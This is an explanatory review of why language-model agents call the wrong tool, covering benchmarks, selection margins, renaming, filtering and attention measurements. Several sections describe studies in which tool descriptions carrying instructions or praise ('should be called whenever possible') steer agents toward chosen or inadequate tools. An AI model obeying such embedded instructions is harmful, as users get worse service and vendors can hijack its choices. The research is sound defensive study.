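# Why language-model agents pick the wrong tool, and whether reordering the prompt or training corrects it

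## How an agent picks a tool and how a wrong pick is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that look up the weather, query a database, send an email or edit a file. The model only produces text. It writes a tool's name and inputs in an agreed format, then ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's prompt as text. Tool selection is the choice of which available tool to run. A wrong choice can be hard to undo, because retrying does not recall a sent email or restore a deleted record. Researchers disagree about why agents call the wrong tool when the right one is in the prompt. The cause determines whether the fix is to rewrite or reorder the prompt, intervene on the model while it runs, or train it further.

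### From request to call

Suppose a user asks an assistant with several hundred tools, "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of answering into four stages: planning the task, selecting a tool, calling it and writing the response. Planning is trivial here because the request contains a single subtask.

Selection usually begins outside the model. A retriever, which is a search program that compares the request with the text of each tool, cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist, mainly to save space in the prompt. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in its post *Advanced tool use* that the definitions of 50 or more tools take up about 72,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while the three to five relevant ones take up about 3,000. The model can't pick a tool that is missing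 from the shortlist. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, even if the shortlist is chosen at random. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) sets out that a random shortlist of K tools out of N contains the one right tool with probability K/N, so 5 out of 50 gives 10% and 25 out of 50 gives 50%. But every extra tool is also a possible distractor, meaning a tool that looks plausible but does not fit the task. From outside, a miss by the retriever can look like a wrong pick by the model. The question here is why the model picks the wrong tool when the right one did reach the prompt.

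The prompt contains each tool's definition but not the code behind it. In the common protocols, a definition consists of a name, a description and a schema of the arguments (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*). The sample in Anthropic's *Define tools* has the name `get_weather`, the description "Get the current weather in a given location", a required text field for the location and an optional field for the temperature unit. Anthropic's software builds a system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation, from all the definitions. Definitions of tools that do the same job can differ a good deal. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analysed 367,174 tools, of which 169 had the name `send_email`. Those 169 tools used 78 different sets of parameters.

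Under the default setting in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model may call a tool or answer directly. If it calls one, it typically generates the tool's name first, token by token, and then the arguments. Names often share a beginning. In the tool list used in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four names start with the token `get` and can't be told apart until the next token. The arguments depend on the name that precedes them. Wu and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs, to switch a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from a weather tool to a search tool. Its argument changed from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". Simply supplying the new name had a similar effect. A wrong pick can therefore produce a well-formed call, which the software runs without reporting an error.

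Finally the tool's output enters the prompt, and the model either calls another tool or answers the user.

### The ranking behind the choice

At no point does the model write out a ranking of the tools. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before. The ranking exists only in those numbers. To recover it, Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, feeds the model each candidate name in turn, as if the model had written it, and records the log-probability, divided by the length of the name so that long names do not lose merely for being long. These scores then go through the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

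$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the shortlist for the Paris request holds three tools: `get_weather`, which reports current conditions, `get_forecast`, which is the correct tool, and `get_stock_price`.

| Tool | Score | Probability | Score after the fix | Probability after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_weather` | 2.0 | 58% | 2.0 | 46% |
| `get_forecast` (correct) | 1.6 | 39% | 2.1 | 51% |
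| `get_stock_price` | -1.0 | 3% | -1.0 | 2% |

Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable next token, the agent calls `get_weather` every time the user asks the question. (Greedy decoding picks tokens, not whole names, but these names differ right after `get`, so the result is the same.) The selection margin is the log-probability of the correct tool minus that of the most probable alternative. The softmax denominator cancels, so the margin is the difference between the two scores, 1.6 - 2.0 = -0.4. A fix that adds 0.5 to the score of `get_forecast` raises the margin to +0.1, so the agent calls `get_forecast` instead.

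The fix raises greedy accuracy on this request from 0% to 100%, but it raises the probability of the correct tool by only 12 percentage points. Greedy accuracy doesn't show how close the choice was, either before or after the fix. If the agent instead samples randomly from the same probabilities, its error rate falls from 61% to 49%. Many studies sample at a lower "temperature", a setting that divides the scores before the softmax. At 0.5, which Blankenstein and colleagues used, the original scores would give `get_weather` 69% and `get_forecast` 31%.

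Computing the selection margin requires knowing which tool is correct, which a deployed agent doesn't. It can instead treat a small gap between its two best candidates as a warning. Wu and colleagues tested this on four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. Gaps between full names scored from 0.54 to 0.88 depending on the model, and gaps between first tokens only 0.56 to 0.61. These figures are rough because each model made only 13 to 61 errors, but the lowest is hardly better than guessing, so some wrong picks evidently have a large gap.

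Outsiders often cannot read a commercial model's probabilities, so Li and colleagues estimate each tool's score from the model's choices. They offer the model the same candidates many times in rotated order, count how often it picks each one, and fit a softmax in which a tool's score is the sum of a term for a single edit to its definition and a term for its place in the list. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of selection by about 2.7. When a model picks the edited version in every trial, no finite coefficient fits, and they mark the estimate as missing.

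### Wrong picks and other errors

Strictly, a pick can be wrong only when just one of the available tools can do the task. `get_weather` can't provide tomorrow's forecast, so calling it to find out whether it will rain tomorrow is an error. If the list held two forecast services of equal quality, either would work. An agent that always called the same one would show a bias, which matters to the company that loses traffic and to a user who gets the slower service, but it would still answer the question. Bias among interchangeable tools therefore doesn't measure the error rate. Li and colleagues found that models strongly preferred some definitions of an email tool over equivalent ones, but when the request included a CC recipient and only one of the two tools could accept it, all five models called that tool.

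An agent can also fail without choosing between rival tools. It may call `get_forecast` with the wrong city or date, which is an argument error. It may also misjudge whether to call a tool at all, either by calling one for a question it could have answered directly or by skipping one it needs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks, including controls that came with tools but called for a direct answer. On those controls, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are nearly the same size, differed by 89 percentage points because the Llama model tended to call a tool whatever the question. When the only tools available are distractors, an unnecessary call can also count as a wrong selection, so *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) counts calls to an inapplicable tool separately from calls made when the prompt contains no tools.

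The share of errors that are wrong picks depends heavily on the test. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorted the output of 18 models into seven categories. For the most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, 91.2% of calls were correct, 4.1% had a wrong argument value and 2.8% a wrong argument type, while unneeded calls and invented names came to about 0.3% each. These results are weak evidence about selection, because 550 of the 750 test items offered only one tool and none of the seven categories is specifically for calls to a real but unsuitable tool. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) instead used tasks in which the argument was a number to copy and the correct tool depended on whether that number was odd or even. All 389 errors that models made from a correct starting point were selection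 errors.

### What the scores count

The most direct measure of selection is function-name accuracy, the share of test items on which the model writes the name of the correct tool. *RGFC* (2026) uses a weaker test with a similar name. Its "Function Name Exact Match" score is 1 for any name in the registry of available functions, 0 for an unregistered name and -1 for no name, so the call to `get_weather` would score 1 whether or not it was the correct tool.

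Full-call accuracy also requires the right arguments. The standard benchmark for it is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues built from functions that experts and users contributed (*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, 2025). In a sample item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version for a testing framework, a user says that a die lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The prompt defines one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, and the expected call sets n to 20, k to 5 and p to 0.6.

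For most items of this kind, the checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name, the parameters and their values, and compares it with a reference. Differences in spacing and punctuation don't affect the result. The comparison is deterministic, which, as *Notation Matters* (2026) points out, avoids the cost and variance of using another language model as judge. When an item requires several calls, one wrong call fails the whole item, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025).

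The die item tests only arguments, because there is nothing to select. The "multiple" categories test selection by defining several functions in the prompt, one of which is right, and the harder "parallel multiple" categories require the model to call several of them (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026). The "irrelevance" categories offer no suitable function, so the right response is to make no call. In the fourth version of the benchmark, the largest set of user-contributed selection items, `live_multiple`, has 1,053 of the 5,106 items, and the irrelevance sets have 1,124 (EvalScope, *BFCL v4*). An overall BFCL score therefore combines selection with several other abilities, and someone interested in selection has to look at the categories separately.

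The two measures can give very different results. Chen ran three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 300 `live_multiple` items. When the models wrote their calls freely, they named the right function 92.9% of the time, but full-call accuracy was between 28% and 77%, depending on the model. Scoring the candidate names one by one on the same items, as in the softmax procedure above, gave a name accuracy of 78.0%. The share of wrong picks rose from 7% to 22% only because the experimenter extracted the choice differently. Percentages from papers that use different procedures are therefore hard to compare, and a repair that works on the larger set of failures may have fewer errors to correct in ordinary use.

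For interchangeable tools accuracy is no help, since every pick is correct. Blankenstein and colleagues use the total variation distance between the observed shares and an even split. With K tools, where tool i receives a share P_i of the calls, it is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

If one of two tools gets 80% of the calls and the other gets 20%, each share is 0.3 away from one half, and the distance is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. This means 30% of all calls would have to move to the other tool to make the split even. The distance is 0 for an even split and at most 1 - 1/K for K tools. Because that maximum is 0.5 for two tools and 0.8 for five, a raw value is hard to interpret without the number of tools.

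The same formula applies to positions in the list. If an agent always calls whichever of two tools is listed first, and sees both orders equally often, each tool gets half the calls. The distance over tools is then 0, but the distance over positions is 0.5. Blankenstein and colleagues computed both distances for seven models, using ten groups of five equivalent tools and 100 requests per group. They rotated the list so that every tool came first once for each request. The average of the two distances ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 across the models. The measure treats an even split as fair by convention, although a buyer who knew that one service was cheaper would want a different split.

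### What can change the choice, and for how long

Tool order is the order of the tool definitions in a prompt, and example order is the order of its worked examples, which pair sample requests with the right calls. Either order can change without the other, so evidence that agents favour the first-listed tool doesn't show whether example order affects their choice. Anthropic's tool definitions have an optional field for sample inputs, but these illustrate the arguments of a single tool, not the choice between tools.

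Training changes the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), while reordering the prompt does not. Three training methods are common. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs, here the correct tool calls for a set of requests, by raising the probability of each token in them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of outputs for the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the log-probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts with a reward and makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In the Paris example, the model picks the correct tool in about two attempts out of five, so RL would have many correct attempts to reward. If the probability were 3%, the model would pick the correct tool only about once in 33 attempts.

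A change in tool selection is durable if it persists when the context changes. New wording is the mildest test, yet Blankenstein and colleagues found that rephrasing the system prompt sometimes changed GPT-3.5's choices among equivalent tools quite drastically. A durable change should also hold when the tools or examples are reordered, when new tools are added, including ones absent from any training data, and when the format changes, for instance because a developer writes the definitions in another notation or splits one tool into two.

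Long episodes are harder because the agent has to work from its own earlier results. When Noorain and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on chains of six calls, it made the right call 57% of the time when given a correct history and 18% when it continued from its own. Much of that drop comes from the scoring, because after one mistake the model can no longer obtain the reference values. When the researchers judged each call by the values the model actually had, an earlier error lowered its accuracy by about 15%, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Developers also keep training their models, often for purposes unrelated to tools, and an update can unintentionally change which tools a model prefers.

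A successful repair may fail these trials if its selection margin is small. The invented fix above left `get_forecast` ahead by 0.1, so any new wording or order that reduces the margin by 0.2 brings the error back. With a margin of 2, the same change would leave the pick correct. Two repairs with identical accuracy on the original test can therefore differ widely in how much rewording or reordering they tolerate.

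Three explanations of wrong picks imply that different repairs will last. The listing explanation is that the names, descriptions, parameters or order of the tools in the prompt favour a wrong tool, so a better listing removes the error. The readout explanation is that the model's internal activations already identify the correct tool, but the late computation that selects the output gives this information too little weight. The training explanation is that earlier training has built a preference for certain tools or calling habits into the model's weights, and only further training can change it.

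## The view that the tool listing causes wrong picks

A model's only information about a tool is its definition. If two tools run the same code and take the same arguments but differ in one sentence of description, that sentence must be why a model calls one more often than the other. This is the best argument for the listing explanation because researchers can test it by editing the sentence. The explanation also appeals to developers who can't retrain a commercial model, since they can still rewrite a description, drop a distractor or shorten the list. An obvious source of distortion is that providers in public tool directories write their own descriptions and earn money from each call.

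### Sentences that attract calls

Faghih and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. They took 258 BFCL items that each came with a single function, and added a copy of the function with the same arguments and an edited description. The two names were identical except for a 1 or 2 at the end. They ran every pair in both orders because models also favour certain positions in the list. They then measured the share of items on which a model called each version with correct arguments. A model could call both versions or neither, so the two shares need not add up to 100%.

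The single edit that worked best was a sentence calling the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and saying it "should be called whenever possible". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then called the edited copy correctly on 78.3% of items and the original on 10.5%, a ratio of 7.48 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the ratio was 7.84 to 1. Each half of the sentence had a smaller effect alone, with GPT-4.1 ratios of 4.41 to 1 for the claim of effectiveness and 3.02 to 1 for the instruction to call the tool. A longer description that combined the full sentence with a usage example, a claim of active maintenance, an endorsement and a user count reached 12.19 to 1 with GPT-4.1 and 11.22 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B.

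Other edits worked much better on GPT-4.1 than on Qwen2.5-7B. Stating that the function is actively maintained gave a ratio of 4.28 to 1 with GPT-4.1 but only 1.76 to 1 with Qwen2.5-7B. Mentioning a famous company or person helped by up to 44% with GPT-4.1 and hardly at all with Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers tested the edits against each other on ten models, the assertive sentence beat the others by 4.76 to 1 on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive, at 17.24 to 1, while the ratio for ToolACE-2-8B, a small model trained for function calling, was 2.06 to 1.

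None of these picks were strictly wrong, because both copies did the job. GPT-4.1 completed 78.9% of the items correctly when one copy carried the assertive sentence and 81.0% when neither did. The experiment shows that a sentence can redirect calls, but not that it can redirect them to a tool that fails.

Another difficulty is that the assertive sentence contains an instruction, and the models may simply have followed it. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, removed that possibility by using praise that contained no instructions, numbers or capability words. Each trial offered two listings built from the same blocks of text and required the model to call exactly one. The praise came in four kinds: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, expert endorsement, and a promise of delighted users. All four together raised a tool's share of the calls by 44 percentage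 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and held back three kinds of application for a single final run, in which the effect was 35 points for nano and 31 for mini.

A single superlative did about as well as a specification that the model could have compared with the request, such as a forecast grid of 9 km. These figures are provisional because two independent raters had not yet confirmed that the praise phrases contained no factual claims.

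Descriptions also differ when nobody is trying to win calls. Blankenstein and colleagues used ten groups of five interchangeable tools with real descriptions, and in each group they swapped the descriptions of the most-called and least-called tools. This shifted about 34% of calls on average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results varied widely between groups. In one group, the two tools traded places in popularity, as the listing explanation predicts. In another, the least popular tool gained a little, and the shares of tools whose descriptions were unchanged also shifted. In a third, almost nothing happened, so something other than the description was maintaining that preference.

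### When the wording leads to an actual error

Wang also praised tools that could not do the task. Some lacked the region or language that the request needed, and neither model picked these, with or without praise, in any of the seven applications tested. Others had a numeric limit that was too small. GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, while GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, and the numeric results come from four applications for nano and two for mini, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

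The effect of praise also varied a good deal by application. For an email to 120 people, where one tool allowed 3 recipients and the other 500, praise raised nano's errors from 0% to 20%. For a 300 MB file, with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB, praise raised them from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 80%. The web search results suggest that praise does more than settle cases in which the model can't do the comparison. Without praise, nano picked the tool with too few results in only 8% of trials, so it could usually tell the two apart, but with praise it picked that tool in 68%. More likely, the model favors the correct tool by a large margin when the other tool lacks a region, and by a small margin that praise can overturn when the other tool falls short on a number. Wang recorded only the choices, not the probabilities, so this remains a guess.

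*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested which kinds of misleading text cause errors by placing "canary tools" among 12 ordinary tools. Each canary is a copy of a real tool altered to have one flaw, so a call to it indicates which property the model overlooked. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model called a canary of each kind when that kind was available. The middle column averages six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the last two columns are for small open models.

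| Flaw in the canary tool | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated capability: claims "research-grade" power that the task does not need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Hidden prerequisite: requires authentication that the description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Wrong scope: works for one fixed case, such as the weather in one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
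| Stale data: the description mentions cached results | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Outdated version: carries an old date | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Impossible argument: requires a key that the agent does not have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Over 120 tasks, the average share of calls that went to canaries ranged from 0.010 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.378 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models in between did not rank by price or prestige. GPT-4.1, at 0.311, did slightly worse than the far smaller Qwen3-8B. Agents that called a canary completed the task 52% of the time when they later switched to a correct tool and 16% of the time when they never switched.

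Exaggerated capability still misleads strong models when most of the other flaws no longer do, probably because nothing in the tool's definition rules it out. In four of the six kinds of flaw, the definition contains a disqualifying fact that a model can find by reading carefully: the old date, the cached data, the wrong city or the impossible argument. The exaggerated tool's description says only that it does everything the plain tool does and more. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of `convert_units`, and nothing in the text suggested that the conversion would fail. The hidden prerequisite is also missing from the description, and it is the second most effective flaw against commercial models, which is consistent with this explanation.

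It also makes the result less serious than it looks. Anand and Chattaraj count the exaggerated tool as wrong because the task doesn't need its advertised power. But if a tool appears able to do the job, choosing it looks more like a bias between seemingly interchangeable tools than a failure to match the tool to the task. When Anand and Chattaraj toned the boast down to "optimized variant with extended precision", GPT-4.1's rate for this kind fell only from 57.9% to 49.2%. The milder text still presents the tool as better than the plain one, so the test can't show whether the model is responding to the boast or reasonably preferring more precision.

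### How many tools the model sees

Even if every tool description is accurate, a long list may cause wrong picks. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy drops by 10 to 16 percentage points when a model sees 100 retrieved items instead of 10, although the longer list almost always contains what the model needs. The obvious fix is to show fewer tools, but it is difficult to decide which ones.

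*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* tests a list whose length varies with the request. A keyword search ranks 370 BFCL functions, and a small program trained by reinforcement learning goes down the ranking, deciding after each tool whether to stop. The program earns a larger reward for finding the correct tool in a shorter list. Its lists averaged 2.2 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the correct tool 93.1% of the time from these lists, compared with 87.1% from fixed lists of five.

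Those percentages count only the requests for which the correct tool was on the list, which was 76.9% of requests with the variable list and 84.2% with the fixed one. Over all requests, the fixed list of five did slightly better, at 73.3% against 71.7%. On the harder requests, where the keyword search ranked the correct tool second to fifth, Claude chose correctly from the variable list 76.8% of the time when the correct tool was on it, and from the fixed list 60.9%. But the variable list contained the correct tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so its overall success was about 48%, against 61% for the fixed list. Part of the apparent improvement in choosing therefore comes from leaving out the requests on which choosing is hard. A list of one tool would score perfectly, because the measure counts only the requests for which that tool is correct.

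Within the fixed list, Claude picked the correct tool 94.9% of the time when it was also the best keyword match, and 60.9% of the time when another tool matched better. This gap would be expected if the model chose on surface text, but there are two other possible reasons for it. The best match also came first in the list, so order may have contributed. The pool also includes near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, of which the scoring accepts only one, so some calls scored as errors may have been valid.

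More distractors do not always cause more errors. When Anand and Chattaraj added all six kinds of canary to every task, the share of calls that went to canaries fell from 0.178 to 0.118 for GPT-5.2. For Qwen3-8B, which got stuck calling them repeatedly, it rose from 0.291 to 0.715. Blankenstein and colleagues varied the size of one group of interchangeable tools from two to five and found that the bias depended more on which tools were listed than on how many.

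In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) filter tools by what the task needs next instead of by similar wording. Each tool has a contract that lists the information it requires and the information it produces. A program searches for the shortest chain of tools from the information at hand to the goal, and shows the model only the next tool in the chain. Suppose a user wants to move a dentist appointment. `update_event` requires an event ID, which the agent doesn't have yet, and `search_events` produces one. The model therefore sees only `search_events`, then only `update_event`. It never sees `delete_event`, which is also about calendars but isn't in the chain.

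On 102 simulated tasks with 100 tools and four models, this raised success from 83% to 99% and cut wrong calls from 1.25 per task to 0.01. Showing the five tools with the best keyword match instead lowered success to 61%, so a short list helps only if the filter selects tools by what the task requires.

But when only one tool is visible, the program selects the tool instead of the model, and it needs contracts that somebody has written and a goal stated in machine-readable form. A request like "Sort out my calendar" doesn't provide such a goal. A variant that showed the whole chain, an average of 1.9 tools per step, left the model a little more to decide and also reached 99%, with 0.03 wrong calls per task. The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools in view, although the filter still removed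 most of the tokens and a few wrong calls.

### Rewriting the definitions

If praise misleads a model, a directory could replace the provider's prose with structured fields, such as a separate line for the maximum number of recipients. Wang tried this on the tasks with numeric limits. GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials when the listings were in prose and the weaker tool carried praise, and in 88% when the listings contained only fields. That comparison changes the format and removes the praise at the same time. The full set of conditions separates the two:

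| Format of the listings | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Deleting the praise and keeping the prose would have brought nano to 84%. Switching to fields as well adds only 4 points, though it adds 26 if the praise stays. GPT-5.4-mini picked the capable tool every time in either format without praise, and with praise the fields did not help it (79% in prose and 75% in fields). Removing praise is therefore the better-supported of the two fixes, at least for these small models and lists of two tools. A provider can also enter a false limit in a field, and Wang did not test any way of verifying the entries.

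Milder measures had smaller effects. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Wang found that a "Sponsored" label cut the share of calls to the tool with the promotional description by 26 to 34 percentage points in four out of five models, but by only 3 points in DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners clearly affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6, cutting the share by 12 points. Providers are unlikely to remove the promotional language themselves. In Wang's simple economic model, each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but when all of them add it, the shares return to where they started.

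Faghih and colleagues doubt that any rule about wording would be enough, since a provider can write whatever it likes about a tool regardless of what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of how each tool has behaved, though they did not build one. Other agents would supply the data, and a trusted third party or a decentralised system would combine it.

Blankenstein and colleagues leave the tool definitions unchanged and have software make the final choice instead of the model. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can do the task, and the software picks one of them at random. In a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools Qwen3-14B listed were suitable, and it listed 88.6% of all the suitable tools. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the tool-level and position-level distances from an even split fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

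Filtering the tools and then drawing one at random works well for interchangeable tools, if the user wants an even split. It helps much less with wrong picks. When only one tool is correct, the result depends entirely on the filter, and the test included no such requests. The filter did worst when only two of the eight tools were suitable, leaving out 23% of the suitable ones. At a similar rate, it would remove the only correct tool from nearly a quarter of requests.

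Names can be at fault as well as descriptions. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, start from a common failure in models of up to about 8 billion parameters, which is to call a tool under a plausible name that isn't in the list. They suspect that the model falls back on names that it met in training, and propose to rename the tools accordingly. The procedure has three steps. The model reads a tool's description and suggests a name for it 32 times. For each suggestion, a program then counts how many of the others are nearly the same:

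$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

Here d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ_max is the length of the longest suggestion. If ℓ_max is 20 characters, two names count as similar when they are at most 4 edits apart. The suggestion with the highest count becomes the new name, and a lookup table links it to the original. For example, `Figlet`, a tool that draws text in ASCII characters, became `ascii_converter`.

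On RoTBench, a test with 568 tools, the new names raised Llama-3.1-8B's selection accuracy from 58.1% to 68.6%. The largest gain on any test was 17 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on items where no tool was suitable and the right response was to say so. Qwen2.5-3B improved only from 48.7% to 50.0% at telling similar tools apart. The gains tended to be smaller in larger models, which rarely invent names.

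Most of the benefit of renaming came from fewer invented tool names, which hardly count as wrong choices between tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, invented names fell by 80%, but confusion between tools with similar functions fell by only 24%. Restricting the model's output to names in the list prevents invented names more directly. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, compared with 55.2% for renaming, although results on the other benchmark were mixed. In longer customer-service dialogues, renaming had almost no effect. Llama-3.1-8B's invented names fell from 115 to 98, and it completed 11.1% of tasks, up from 9.7%.

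It is also unclear whether the new names work because they are familiar to the model or because they are better. Human raters preferred them to the originals in about half the comparisons and preferred the originals in only a tenth. When two software engineers renamed the tools by hand, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on similar tools rose from 61.5% to 69.3%, almost as much as with the automatic names (70.4%). Names generated by one model usually helped other models too. A developer could probably get much of the improvement by replacing brand names with plain descriptions of what the tools do.

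### What the text does not explain

If models choose tools based on surface text, their choices should be predictable from that text. Blankenstein and colleagues measured seven features of each of their 50 tools, including the length and readability of the description, the number of parameters, the number of promotional words and the similarity between the description and the requests. Similarity to the requests was the best predictor. Its correlation with a tool's share of the calls was 0.41 for Qwen3 235B and 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 50 tools.

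A linear regression on all seven features had an R², the share of the variation it accounts for, between 0.143 and 0.387, depending on the language model. Even these values overstate how much the features explain, because with 50 tools, seven columns of random numbers would reach an R² of about 0.14 on average. For GPT-4.1 mini, which had the lowest value, the features explained no more than noise would. A more flexible statistical method did worse. The measured features therefore leave most of the preference unexplained. The text could still be the cause, because a language model may react to features that nobody has measured.

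In the scrambling experiments, a harder test, the researchers replaced the names, descriptions and parameter descriptions with random text, which left the model almost nothing meaningful to choose on. The calls became more concentrated, whereas they should have spread out more evenly if the meaning of the text created the preferences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the distance from an even split rose from about 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.43 when the descriptions were unreadable, whether or not the names were scrambled too. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. Every tool appeared in every position equally often, so a preference for the top of the list can't produce this result.

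Defenders of the listing explanation have a partial answer. Scrambling changed which tools the models called more than any other edit did, which confirms that the text strongly influences which tool they favour. Even random text can act as a cue, and some fields of the parameter schemas remained readable, so a cue that is normally too weak to matter may have decided the choice once the stronger ones were gone. But this answer doesn't support the idea that better descriptions would remove the bias, because the models had favourites even when no description meant anything. Something other than meaning produces those favourites, and the same researchers found that extra training on one tool's documentation could raise its share of calls with the listing unchanged.

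These experiments concern bias among interchangeable tools. Differences in how models respond to identical text are better evidence about errors. All eight models received the same canary definitions, and the weakest called them about 36 times as often as the strongest. Wang's results show that rewriting a definition can prevent an error, but the original definition causes that error only in susceptible models. Developers who use the strongest models therefore have less to gain from editing definitions.

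A model may still work out which tool is correct when a listing is misleading. GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool with the adequate limit in 84% of trials when both listings were plain prose. When praise was added to the other tool's listing, its accuracy fell to 49%, even though both limits were still stated in the same words. The model may have stopped comparing the limits, or it may have compared them correctly and then given the result too little weight. Its choices would look the same in either case, so only measurements inside a model can distinguish the two.

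## The view that the model finds the right tool but fails to pick it

If the readout explanation is right, GPT-5.4-nano compared the two limits correctly but called the tool with the praise anyway. A clearer definition would then help little, because the model has already got what it needs from the text. A small change to its activations at the right point should correct the pick. Outsiders can't record or change GPT-5.4-nano's activations to test this, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

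### Attention and hidden states

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the prompt. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, about 30 in the smaller models discussed here, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token. If the prompt ends where the tool's name should begin, that hidden state determines the first token of the name.

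Attention is the part of each layer that carries information from one token to another. At each position, the model assigns a weight to every token up to that point. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with more weight contribute more to the hidden state. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. If the last token of the prompt gives a large weight to the definition of `get_forecast`, information from that definition enters the hidden state that determines which tool the model picks. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the choice, because that information may be irrelevant to choosing a tool.

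### Attention when the pick is wrong

Chen tested whether models overlook the correct tool by measuring how much attention each tool definition receives. For a definition T, the amount in one layer is

$$m_\ell(T) = \frac{1}{H\,|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{k \in T} A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,k}$$

where A is the weight that head h gives to token k from position q, H is the number of heads, and Q is the set of positions doing the attending. Averaging over layers gives m(T). The attention margin compares the correct tool with the average distractor:

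$$\text{attention margin} = m(\text{correct}) - \overline{m(\text{distractors})}$$

Suppose that in the Paris example `get_forecast` receives 5% of the attention, `get_weather` 4% and `get_stock_price` 1%. The rest goes to the request, the instructions and the very first token, which tends to draw a lot of attention whatever its content. The attention margin is 0.05 - 0.025 = 0.025. This is positive even though the selection margin in the same example was -0.4, so the model attends most to the correct tool but calls another one. If the readout explanation is right, this combination should be common.

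The three models in Chen's BFCL experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, picked the wrong tool in 198 of 900 trials. In 80% of those failures, the correct tool drew the most attention from the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any of the call. Picking a definition at random would find the correct tool 21% of the time. In 90% of the failures, the correct tool drew more attention than the tool the model picked.

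This is good evidence against the simple version of the listing explanation, in which the model overlooks the correct definition because the prompt is crowded. But when the models wrote their calls freely, a randomly chosen right pick had a larger attention margin than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. Failures therefore involve relatively less attention to the correct tool, even if it usually still gets more than any other. The measure also adds up the weights of all the tokens in a definition, so a long definition can score highly because of its length. That would explain the 80% only if the correct tools tended to have longer definitions than the distractors.

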